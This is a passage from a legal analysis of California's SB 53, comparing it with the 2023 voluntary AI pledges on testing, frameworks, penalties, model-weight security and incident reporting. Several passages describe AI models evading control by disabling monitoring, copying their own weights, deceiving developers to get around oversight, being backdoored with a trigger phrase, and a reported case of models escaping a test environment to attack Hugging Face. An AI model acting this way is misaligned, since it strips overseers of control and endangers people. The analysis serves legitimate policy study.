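SB 53 covers less cyber risk than the pledge, which also covered help to human attackers. If a gang used a model to write malicious code but chose the targets and ran the attack itself, the attack would arguably fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, even if it did $2 billion of damage. It would qualify if the gang gave the model a goal and left it to work unsupervised. More attacks will meet the definition as models do more of the work alone, but a developer that assessed only the risks listed in the statute could ignore a serious way that attackers already use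 models.

Self-replication and evading control overlap only partly. A model can copy itself to another server because its user told it to, and it can evade control just by switching off its monitoring. Loss of control is probably the better target for a law about danger, since copying files is harmless in itself. But the pledge had the advantage of drawing attention to a specific ability that a company can test for before anything goes wrong.

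SB 53 omits bias and discrimination entirely. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly committee described election deepfakes, biased systems and job losses, and acknowledged that some of these harms had already happened, while loss of control was still debated. The committee explained the definition using the California Report's idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond earlier technology such as search engines. In the committee's view, each of the three kinds of conduct would once have required expert knowledge.

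That argument explains why SB 53 covers help with weapons but excludes public information. It justifies less well the omission of discrimination and mass persuasion, where a model may also add something new by working cheaply at enormous scale. A better defence is that a law about rare disasters needs different tests and regulators from a law about everyday unfairness. Still, SB 53 contains no counterpart to the pledge on societal risks.

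### Penalties and false statements

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, or failing to follow its own framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only California's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

The September 2025 amendments reduced the maximum fine from $10 million in an earlier draft to $1 million. Some descriptions give the higher figure; *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, for example, mentions fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations.

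The maximum penalty for a single violation is small for companies of this size, at 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it. The total could grow if a court counted many violations, but the statute does not specify how to count them, for instance whether each day without a required report is a new violation. The trade groups called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The law includes no such grace period, though a court would have to consider the severity of the error.

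SB 53 imposes duties on smaller frontier developers, but its penalty section does not apply to them. If a company with $300 million in revenue trained a frontier model and failed to report a critical safety incident, it would break the law but face no penalty under that section. Its employees could still sue over retaliation under a separate part of the act.

The final bill dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, so much of the Attorney General's evidence about whether a company follows its framework will have to come from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove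 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so an outside red-teamer who reported such a danger would have to rely on other laws.

The rule against false statements is the largest change from the pledges. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive's sincere but careless assurance might not qualify.

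The rule applies to interviews and blog posts as well as to the documents that SB 53 requires, so it may give companies a reason to keep quiet. Commenters debated this under *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary of the act. One thought that the risk of liability would discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. Someone replied that companies cannot stay silent because they have to publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers do have to publish these documents, but companies still have a reason to avoid voluntary statements. Another commenter guessed that bad faith would be hard to prove in court, which would weaken both the rule and its chilling effect.

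By contrast, if a company broke a 2023 pledge, critics could embarrass it, and a regulator could try to show that the promise had deceived consumers. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, doubted that embarrassment would be enough, telling Fortune (2023) that many technology companies had not lived up to earlier voluntary pledges. Consumer law was also poorly suited to the pledge on model weights. Under SB 53, the Attorney General does not have to show that a consumer was misled. If a large developer falsely claimed that only a handful of employees could access its weights, the state could treat the claim as a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk.

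SB 53's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so the FTC and the states can still pursue deceptive claims. The law does not authorise the Attorney General to block the release of a model.

### Whether SB 53 ends the pledges

The companies said they intended their pledges to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Whether a state law can satisfy that clause matters most for promises SB 53 leaves out, such as the one on bias, and for signatories it does not cover.

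There is a reasonable case that it can. The clause does not contain the word "federal", and the pledges were "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", which fairly describes SB 53. The act covers testing, weights, incidents and public reports, the most important safety matters in the 2023 text. Brookings argues that it effectively sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states.

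The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (September 2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action", meaning federal action. A contemporary article, Mondaq's *AI Leaders Commit to White House-Supported Guidelines*, similarly tied the end of the pledges to when federal regulators would act.

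The phrase "substantially the same issues" is a bigger obstacle. SB 53 does not require companies to label AI-generated images, study discrimination or reward outsiders who find flaws, and it covers the other promises only where they concern catastrophic risk. It also imposes nothing on signatories that have never trained a frontier model, such as Adobe, so it would be odd if it released them from their promises.

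The better reading is that SB 53 ended none of the pledges. Each pledge could instead be treated as ending when a law covers its subject, so that a large frontier developer would be free of its promise to report publicly on new models but still bound by its promise on bias. That would be sensible policy, but it fits the wording poorly, since the clause on when the pledges end refers to "these voluntary commitments" as a group. SB 53's own clause preserving other duties does not settle the matter, because it protects duties "imposed under other law", and no law imposed the pledges.

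A company accused of deceiving the public could still use the ambiguity in its defense. OpenAI, for example, reprinted the duration clause on its website alongside the promises, so it could argue that it had told readers the promises were temporary. A company could also cite the word "intend" in its defense.

A federal law would be a much clearer trigger. Members of both parties in Congress had proposed one by the summer of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. A weak federal statute that covered roughly the same issues and overrode state law could therefore end both the pledges and the duties California imposes.

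## From red-teaming to a published safety framework in SB 53

SB 53 does not use the word "red-teaming". The companies had promised to test their models, but the act instead requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, defined as documented "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, so whether and how a developer must test a model depends largely on what it wrote in its framework.

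In the enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of writing, using and publishing these frameworks. The finding describes this as an industry best practice. It does not mention the White House pledges or use the word "committed", which appeared in the summer draft.

Supporters of the bill described it in similar terms. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. In a letter reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the bill's sponsors called its demands on large companies minimal compared with what those companies already did voluntarily.

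In the same finding, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the rest of the act requires less. SB 53 sets no minimum quality for a framework, so two frameworks may both comply and have little in common beyond the ten required topics. By contrast, companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give the EU AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria for managing risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

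### What the framework must describe

Six of the ten matters that SB 53 requires a published safety framework to cover are closest to the 2023 commitment to test models. The other four are the use of recognised standards and best practices, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights, and the response to critical safety incidents.

| Matter | What the developer must describe | What the act leaves open |
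|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie and what evidence counts |
| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in response to those assessments | Which safeguards, and how much risk may remain |
| Deployment decisions | How it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house | Who decides, and whether a bad result stops the release |
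| Third parties | How it approaches using them to assess risks and safeguards | Who they are, what access they get and, arguably, whether to use any |
| Governance | How it makes sure that staff carry out these processes | Whether a board, an officer or a committee is in charge |
| Internal use | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | What counts as internal use |

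SB 53 is looser than the pledge on testing. Its closest provision to a duty to test is the entry on thresholds, which uses the verb "assess". A developer could assess a model by giving it a multiple-choice virology exam, or by reasoning from the results of a smaller model in the same family. Neither is red-teaming, because nobody tries to get past the model's safeguards.

SB 53 is somewhat stricter about deployment decisions than the 2023 commitments. Ee and O'Brien had observed that the 2023 text didn't require companies to brief senior staff on test results before a release. A large frontier developer now has to explain how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it doesn't have to promise that any result would stop the release. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, complains that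 a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. That is correct unless the company's own framework promises to act, in which case the company must keep that promise.

The part on internal use goes beyond the pledge, under which a company that kept a powerful model for its own engineers had promised nothing about testing it. This gap matters in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. One of the models had not been released to the public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

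SB 53 does not define "internal use", but the term seems to cover a test in a sealed environment. A company might argue that such a test is not a use, but the act expressly includes the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and a model can do that during a test as easily as while writing code for the company's staff. The entry on deployment decisions is narrower because it covers internal use only when that use is extensive, a term the act also does not define.

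### Whether a developer may say it uses no outside testers

The hardest question about SB 53's framework duty is whether a framework would comply if its section on third parties said that the developer's own staff carry out all assessments, without outside evaluators. The question is hard because much of the 2023 promise depended on independent experts.

The wording gives some support to a strict reading, under which a developer must use third parties. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "all of the following", and the list includes "using third parties". The act uses "how" rather than "whether", and describing how one uses third parties seems to presuppose using them. A court must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

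But a developer can truthfully describe how it "approaches" outside assessment by saying that it uses none. The legislature's own papers support this reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysing the September 2025 text, wrote that the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The committee expected a framework to disclose "whether third parties are involved". The Senate's floor analysis also uses the phrase "whether and how". California courts often consult such analyses when a statute is unclear.

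The bill's history also supports the committee. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) outlines the summer 2025 version, which had a separate section headed "Independent third-party audit requirements". The legislature later removed the audits. It would be odd for a duty to use outsiders to survive in a list of topics after the legislature deleted the section that imposed one. Liberal construction does not help the strict reading much either, because the legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency", and a company that admits it uses no outside testers is being transparent.

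So the better view is that a framework must address third parties, even if only to say that the developer uses none. A framework that omits them would not comply, and a developer that fails to publish a compliant framework can face a penalty.

Summaries of the act can make its third-party provision sound stricter than it is. The National Law Review describes a framework that covers how the company "leverages independent third-party evaluators". The statute refers only to "third parties" and does not define the term, so a consultancy that earns most of its income from the developer would probably qualify. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), uses "audit" to describe how third parties review the effectiveness of safeguards, while the statute uses "assess". An audit is usually a check against a standard, which SB 53 does not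 provide.

ARI goes further, arguing that nothing prevents a large company from saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The committee's phrase "whether and how" is consistent with this, but the statute is less so. It requires a framework to consist of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a page saying that the company has none is hard to call a framework. The entry on thresholds likewise refers to thresholds that the developer uses. A company that refused to adopt any protocols or thresholds would probably lose in court, but one that set a single very high threshold, had two employees check it once a year and described all this accurately would probably win, even though the public would be little better off.

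The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had the opposite worry and told the legislature that the bill demanded an impractical level of planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario". That demand is hard to find in the bill's text, which lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

SB 53 is looser than the pledge on outside testing, though there was a practical case for caution about requiring it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described outside assessment of frontier models as relying on voluntary participation by a few developers. The evaluators were a few government agencies and a small number of specialised private groups, such as METR and Apollo Research. If every large developer had needed an outside test before every release, waits for these evaluators could have delayed product launches. The evaluators are also not fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California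 Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Wiener evidently did not think SB 53 already required outside checks. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he predicted audit provisions could return under California's next governor. Newsom acted sooner, releasing recommendations in November that would make independent testing compulsory. Politicians' statements after a law passes are weak evidence of its meaning, but these agree with the committee.

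### What "implement" and "comply with" add

The committee's reading concerns what a company has to write. The act is much stricter about whether the company then follows what it wrote. A large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty, even if nobody is hurt and the law never required the commitment it broke. Anthropic and ARI disagreed about whether the law was good enough, but they agreed on this effect. Anthropic wrote in its letter that the bill would bring public accountability for a framework's commitments, backed by monetary penalties, and ARI accepted that SB 53 legally binds developers to their own commitments.

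This helps explain a disagreement among the bill's critics. *More on SB 53*, from the newsletter Out of Control, which opposed the bill, conceded that, unlike SB 1047, it contained no substantive rules on how companies develop models. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complaining that the bill regulates "how the technology is developed". The newsletter is right about the text the legislature passed. McCune has a point about what happens afterwards, because the framework a company writes and publishes becomes a set of rules for how it develops models.

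How much a framework binds the company that wrote it still depends on the wording. "We will test" is a commitment, "we aim to test" is barely one, and "we have worked with outside testers" describes the past. The 2023 pledges had the same weakness, but a group of companies and the White House agreed on that wording together, while SB 53 lets each company's lawyers choose their own.

A company that fails to follow its framework violates the act even if it sincerely tried to comply. The act's exemption for honest and reasonable statements applies only to the rule against false statements.

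Violations may be hard to prove because, as ARI pointed out, the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions. California's Department of Justice expected to need only eight staff positions and about $2 million a year for its work under the bill, which at that stage included reviewing incident reports as well as investigations and enforcement.

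Companies will, however, generate some of the evidence themselves. A large frontier developer must run an anonymous channel through which employees responsible for safety can report violations of the act, including the company's failure to follow its own framework. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. *More on SB 53* objected that these briefings would create records for plaintiffs' lawyers to use and lead companies to treat compliance as a formality. The same records would help the Attorney General show that directors knew a promised test had not taken place.

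Outsiders may not see every commitment in a published framework, because the developer can redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. It presumably must still comply with the commitments it redacts.

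### Two invented frameworks

Alder and Birch are two imaginary large frontier developers. Alder writes in its framework, "An independent laboratory will test every new frontier model for help with biological weapons before we release it." Birch writes in its own, "We use third parties to test our models where appropriate." Both frameworks address the use of third parties, and both satisfy SB 53.

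In March each company finishes a new model. No outside laboratory can start testing for three weeks and a rival is about to launch, so both companies release their models without waiting for the tests.

The Attorney General can make the case against Alder with just the release date and the date of the laboratory's report. If the report came after the release or never came, Alder failed to comply with its framework. Alder can argue that the breach was minor, perhaps because its own staff ran similar tests. If Alder has told the public that it followed its framework, that false statement may be a second violation.

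The Attorney General would have to prove that outside testing was appropriate for this Birch model, and the framework gives no criterion for deciding that. An email in which Birch's head of safety called an outside test essential would help. So would evidence that Birch had never used an outside tester for any model, because Birch could then hardly claim to use them where appropriate. Without such evidence, the Attorney General probably has no case.

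The result looks worse over a longer period. Suppose each company releases ten models, and outsiders test nine of Alder's before release but only two of Birch's. Alder has one clear violation and Birch most likely has none, although Alder arranged far more outside testing, so a lawyer at Alder would be right to recommend Birch's wording.

The small penalty weakens both this incentive and the promise. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in nearly $29 million in three weeks. If waiting for the laboratory cost it 4 percent of that, the delay would cost more than the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation. Because the legal risk is small, Alder might keep its strict wording and then break its promise when a rival is about to launch.

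Other pressures favour precise wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that comparing frameworks publicly lets outsiders see whether a company's practices improve or regress between versions. It also argues that when one company publishes detailed thresholds or engages outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to call such commitments impractical. Business customers can use the same comparison to judge the risks they take on. SB 53 helps because every large developer must now publish a framework, so outsiders can at least compare Birch's vague wording with Alder's promise.

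Alder could also write a better promise, committing to an outside test before every release unless its head of safety first records in writing why the company is going ahead without one. This would leave room for a real emergency, and the Attorney General could still check whether the record exists and when it was written. SB 53 permits this wording but gives companies no reason to choose it over "where appropriate".

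### Changing the framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. This deadline applies to publishing a change that the company has already decided to make. The National Law Review instead describes a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change, which could suggest that new events trigger the deadline.

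ARI objects that a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy", even at the expense of public safety. This is true, since the state does not approve changes and the act sets no test for a good justification. A company could apparently just say that its competitors do not make the same commitment. The reason does have to be honest, because a false account of why a company weakened its safeguards could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

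Even so, the rule is stricter than anything in the 2023 commitments, which had no procedure for changing or abandoning a promise. A signatory could stop external red-teaming without telling the public. Alder would have to publish the change and its reason for making it, which journalists and rivals could then challenge.

Alder could adopt Birch's wording on 1 March, release its model untested on 2 March and publish the new framework with its reasons on 31 March, within the 30 days allowed. It is unclear whether the new wording would protect Alder on 2 March. The Attorney General could argue that a company must follow its published framework, since the act imposes the duties to publish a framework and to follow it in the same sentence. Alder could answer that the 30-day allowance would have little point if a change had no effect until publication.

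Alder would be unwise to rely on that answer. For those weeks its website would still promise an independent test before every release. Readers would assume one had taken place, and Alder could face a claim that it misled the public. The report it must publish with the new model also has to summarise how much outside evaluators were involved, so readers should learn of the missing test on the day of release.

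SB 53 does not define "material" either. Replacing "every new frontier model" with "where appropriate" would surely be a material change. But if Alder switched to a cheaper laboratory that ran half as many tests, it could argue that its promise of an independent test had not changed, so it had nothing to announce.

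## Security of model weights in SB 53

The companies made fairly concrete promises in 2023 about protecting their models from theft. They would limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an appropriately secure environment. SB 53 has one clause on the subject, which requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it approaches cybersecurity practices that secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by "internal or external parties".

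The clause mentions none of the three measures and sets no minimum. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so the act does not require a start-up with a very powerful model and $400 million in revenue to secure its weights or explain how it does so.

### From three measures to one clause

Like the 2023 pledge, SB 53 refers to "unreleased" model weights and addresses threats from insiders. Officials in 2023 were also worried about foreign states. Ee and O'Brien noted that the head of the National Security Agency and the US cyberspace ambassador had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. SB 53's term "external parties" covers both foreign intelligence services and amateur hackers, but the act does not specify which of them a developer should be able to stop.

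SB 53's protection against "modification" is not in the 2023 pledge, whose stated aim was to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", meaning a leak or theft. An employee could do great damage without copying the weights, for instance by retraining a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The company would then ship the altered model to its customers. SB 53 requires a framework to address this kind of tampering only if it is unauthorised, so the clause would not cover a harmful change that the company's management ordered.

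In SB 53, the legislature also dropped the pledge's comparison with the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, and it added no similar standard. The comparison was a weak standard, but an employee could have used it to judge whether the company had kept its promise. A company that closely monitored who opened its chip designs but not who opened the weights would have broken the pledge.

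The clause also doesn't cover an intruder who uses a stolen login to run a model on the company's own servers, because the intruder neither modifies nor transfers the weights. The drafters recognised this distinction elsewhere in the act, where the definition of a critical safety incident lists "unauthorized access" to weights separately from modification and exfiltration (copying them out). The clause applies awkwardly to a model that copies its own weights to an outside server, since "parties" normally means people or organisations. That risk fits better under the framework's entry on internal use, which covers models that get around oversight.

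### Why both texts stop at unreleased weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them, so there is nothing left to steal. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, also covers only closed weights and calls open ones "a whole other situation".

SB 53 does not define "unreleased," which could cause confusion because companies sell access to many leading models without publishing the weights. The word describes the weights, so the clause should still apply after a product launches, as long as the weights stay private. If the clause stopped applying at launch, it would exclude the models that thieves most want.

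SB 53 does not restrict a developer's decision to publish a model's weights, and its clause on securing weights applies only until the developer publishes them. The act counts making a model available for "modification, copying" as deployment, so the developer must still follow its framework's rules on assessing risk before deployment and publish a report on the model.

Meta goes further than the pledge or SB 53 requires by considering how dangerous a model is when deciding whether to keep its weights private. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, quotes Meta's policy of limiting access to a high-risk model to "a core research team". For a moderate-risk model, Meta's security measures "will depend on the release strategy".

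### How specialists grade weight security

A claim that model weights are secure is hard to judge unless it specifies the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, provides a widely used grading scheme. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and grouped attackers by their resources, from opportunistic criminals to state operations. They then estimated how feasible each attack would be for each group.

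The result was five security levels, with preliminary benchmarks for reaching them. Level 1 is enough to stop amateurs, and Level 3 is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for Level 5, describes that level as one that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state attackers.

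Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would stop a gang that has bribed one engineer, but probably not an intelligence service that can bribe two or tamper with the approval software. The same measure therefore contributes more to one security level than to another, and a list of measures alone is not enough to determine a company's level.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted in METR's comparison, ties these levels to what a model can do. It recommends security in line with RAND's level 2 for a model that gives attackers with low to medium resources significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, but adds that the whole field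 must adopt this level. Level 2 looks low for a model that helps people make weapons, though outsiders can make that criticism only because Google published a level. On RAND's scale, a company needs level 3 to stop organised cybercriminals, and such a model is an obvious target for them.

SB 53 does not refer to these levels or any others. Its closest provision requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the industry agreed on a standard for weight security, developers would have to address it, though they might not have to meet it.

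### What OpenAI and xAI promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's framework under SB 53. xAI dated its framework 30 December 2025, two days before the act took effect (xAI, 2025), and issued a later version effective 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). The table compares the security sections of the two 2026 documents with the pledge, which OpenAI signed and xAI did not.

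| Matter | 2023 pledge | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | People whose job function requires it | "authorized personnel"; examples of controls include multi-party approval and detailed logging | "role-based access controls" |
| Insiders | A detection programme | Screening, regular training and monitoring for anomalous activity | Listed among the attackers to defend against |
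| Environment | "appropriately secure" | Encryption, guarded buildings and restricted outbound traffic by default | Encryption and real-time monitoring |
| Tampering | Not mentioned | A general aim of protecting the "integrity" of critical assets | Not mentioned for weights |
| Attackers | Insiders | Insiders | Insiders, sophisticated non-state actors and state-sponsored actors |

SB 53 left out the pledge's three measures, but OpenAI's framework covers all of them, in more detail than the pledge did. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so these measures are now legally binding on OpenAI. Some are specific enough to check. For example, an investigator could find out whether the company encrypts its weights "at rest and in transit", meaning in storage and while moving them.

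Other parts of OpenAI's framework are much less firm. The company promises "appropriate security mitigations" and introduces multi-party approval with "e.g.", so it could argue that this control was only an example and that it had not committed to using it everywhere. It also says it "may" monitor and log how staff receive access. The framework does not specify how many people can access the weights or which outside attackers the defences should stop.

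xAI takes nearly the opposite approach, with fewer measures but more about attackers. It promises to maintain a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defences are designed to protect against, and to review it at least every year. But the framework does not reproduce that document, and "designed to" describes an aim. The security section also mentions monitoring to prevent "unauthorized transfer" of weights without mentioning unauthorised modification, which SB 53 requires a framework to address. Access controls and encryption make tampering harder too, so xAI could say that it covered the subject indirectly.

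An earlier xAI policy, which METR quotes, described security standards "sufficient to prevent" the theft of critical model information "by a motivated non-state actor". The June 2026 section on security does not repeat this stronger claim. xAI may have had good reasons for removing it, but it was the claim that a successful theft by criminals would most easily have disproved.

OpenAI and xAI both cite general security standards, including SOC 2 Type II, an audit that tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. OpenAI also lists ISO 27001 certification, which concerns how an organisation manages information security. xAI also bases its security on NIST 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive government information held by contractors. These standards bring in outside checks that SB 53 does not require, but they were not written for model weights, and a certificate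 does not establish that a company could stop a particular kind of attacker.

Companies may also keep their most demanding promises outside their SB 53 frameworks. Anthropic published its framework on 19 December 2025, the first from a major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond legal requirements. The version of that policy quoted by METR set a standard for certain models of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed the attackers this covered. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework alongside the framework it wrote for regulators.

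It is uncertain whether SB 53 makes the voluntary documents binding. The act defines a frontier AI framework by its content, so a company's voluntary policy may qualify whatever the company calls it. OpenAI's statement that its two documents "together describe" its practices would help the Attorney General argue that its voluntary policy qualifies. OpenAI would answer that it had clearly designated one document as its framework under the act. Either way, a company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy could be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

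### Redaction and what remains for enforcement

The right to redact a framework for cybersecurity matters most for the details on weights, because almost any useful detail about defences could help an attacker. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and lists public disclosure of a developer's safety protocol, "often in redacted form", among their shared elements. Nearly all of these rules also require security measures such as protecting weights.

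SB 53 allows only "necessary" redactions, so a developer that blacked out its entire section on weights would have trouble defending it. But outsiders cannot judge necessity without seeing the missing text. The developer keeps the full version for five years and does not have to send it to the state, so to see it the Attorney General would have to demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit. Until then, the only public evidence is the developer's description of what it removed, which it can shorten if a fuller description would create a security risk.

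A developer that writes down a specific security measure and redacts it has to keep the text and presumably has to comply with it. It can avoid both obligations by leaving the measure out. The redaction rule thus gives cautious lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording, even though the legislature evidently meant it to let companies be specific safely. OpenAI's section on security is two pages of general description with no visible redactions.

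If a criminal gang copied a company's unreleased weights, the theft alone would not show that the company had violated the clause. SB 53 does not require a company's security to work, so a company that honestly described weak security and then provided it would have complied. To show a violation, the Attorney General would need to find a difference between what the company wrote and what it did. The case would be strong if the company's framework promised that two people would approve every transfer and the gang needed only one engineer's password. If the framework promised "appropriate" controls, experts for each side would dispute what that word required. The duty to report such a theft is separate and depends on what happens afterwards.

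The rule against false statements also covers what a company tells customers and journalists about its security. A claim that the weights were safe could be exempt as an honest and reasonable statement if the company had commissioned competent tests and passed them. A violation would be easier to prove if security staff had warned managers beforehand. The act's whistleblower protection probably covers employees who guard the weights, since theft of weights can be a critical safety incident.

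### Whether a duty to describe is weaker

SB 53's wording is looser than the pledge's, except that it adds tampering. The companies had promised three kinds of protection, whereas the act requires a developer to describe whatever protection it has chosen. The duty to follow the framework partly makes up for this by making the description binding. The public can also read the description, whereas most signatories had published nothing that earned a point for weight security in Wang and colleagues' study. But a company can still promise little, and the act gives the Attorney General no ground to object that its security is poor.

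There is a reasonable case for leaving the measures open, because attackers adapt and legislatures are slow to amend statutes. Anthropic argues for disclosure rules that do not "lock in specific technical approaches that may not make sense over time", and Google expects the measures needed for each security level in its framework to "evolve substantially". A law that prescribed a particular encryption method could leave companies spending money on it after it became obsolete.

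This argument works better against naming technologies than against requiring the measures in the pledge. Limiting access to people who need it was sensible long before AI and still is. In *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic itself called "two-party control" necessary for securing advanced AI systems and accepted that governments might eventually have to make security measures compulsory. OpenAI has since called for stronger security duties as well. The legislature could have required access limits, insider monitoring and a secure environment, and let each company choose the technical means.

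SB 53 also lets developers choose their security measures but fixes what those measures must protect, which is model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier grading scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of this knowledge. xAI describes defences against distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers or reasoning in bulk and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. The clause covers neither kind of theft because neither involves the transfer of weights.

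The worry that published detail helps attackers is also partly justified. A list of the people who can approve a transfer would help a spy. A general account of the defences is less risky. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) disclosed that the company limits how fast data can leave the systems holding its weights and requires two people to authorise access. Whether to publish security levels is harder to decide, because a company that admits to being at level 2 tells better-equipped attackers that they would probably succeed.

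Confidential reporting to the state would have avoided most of this problem. SB 53 already requires it for the risks from large developers' internal use of their models. Developers send summaries of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the act exempts the reports from public records requests. The legislature could have required a fuller account of weight security in the same way, but the act leaves that account in the company's own files.

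## From information sharing to incident reporting in SB 53

The pledge on information sharing changed the most of the four on its way into law. The 2023 text described a forum where companies could share information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards, while working closely with governments. SB 53 instead requires frontier developers to report four kinds of event confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and does not require them to warn other companies.

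The White House had described the pledge to the public even more broadly. According to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the signatories would share information "across the industry and with governments, civil society, and academia". SB 53 is much stricter about the events it lists, because developers must report them by a deadline, but it covers far fewer subjects, and the information goes only to public authorities.

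The reporting duty probably did not come from the pledge. SB 1047 had already included a requirement to report to the state, and the California Report recommended compulsory reports modeled on those in aviation and medicine. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary of that report by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, mentions a public registry of AI incidents. SB 53 required the reports but kept them from the public.

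### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, lists these events:

| Event | Condition for reporting |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or copying of them | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
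| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | No harm needed, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

One injured person is enough to make a theft of weights or a loss of control reportable, and the act sets no minimum severity for the injury. Property damage alone makes neither reportable. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of business records without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report a loss of control. The event also could not count as a materialised catastrophic risk, because the damage would be below $1 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary adds "major property damage" to the loss-of-control entry, but the enacted text does not include it.

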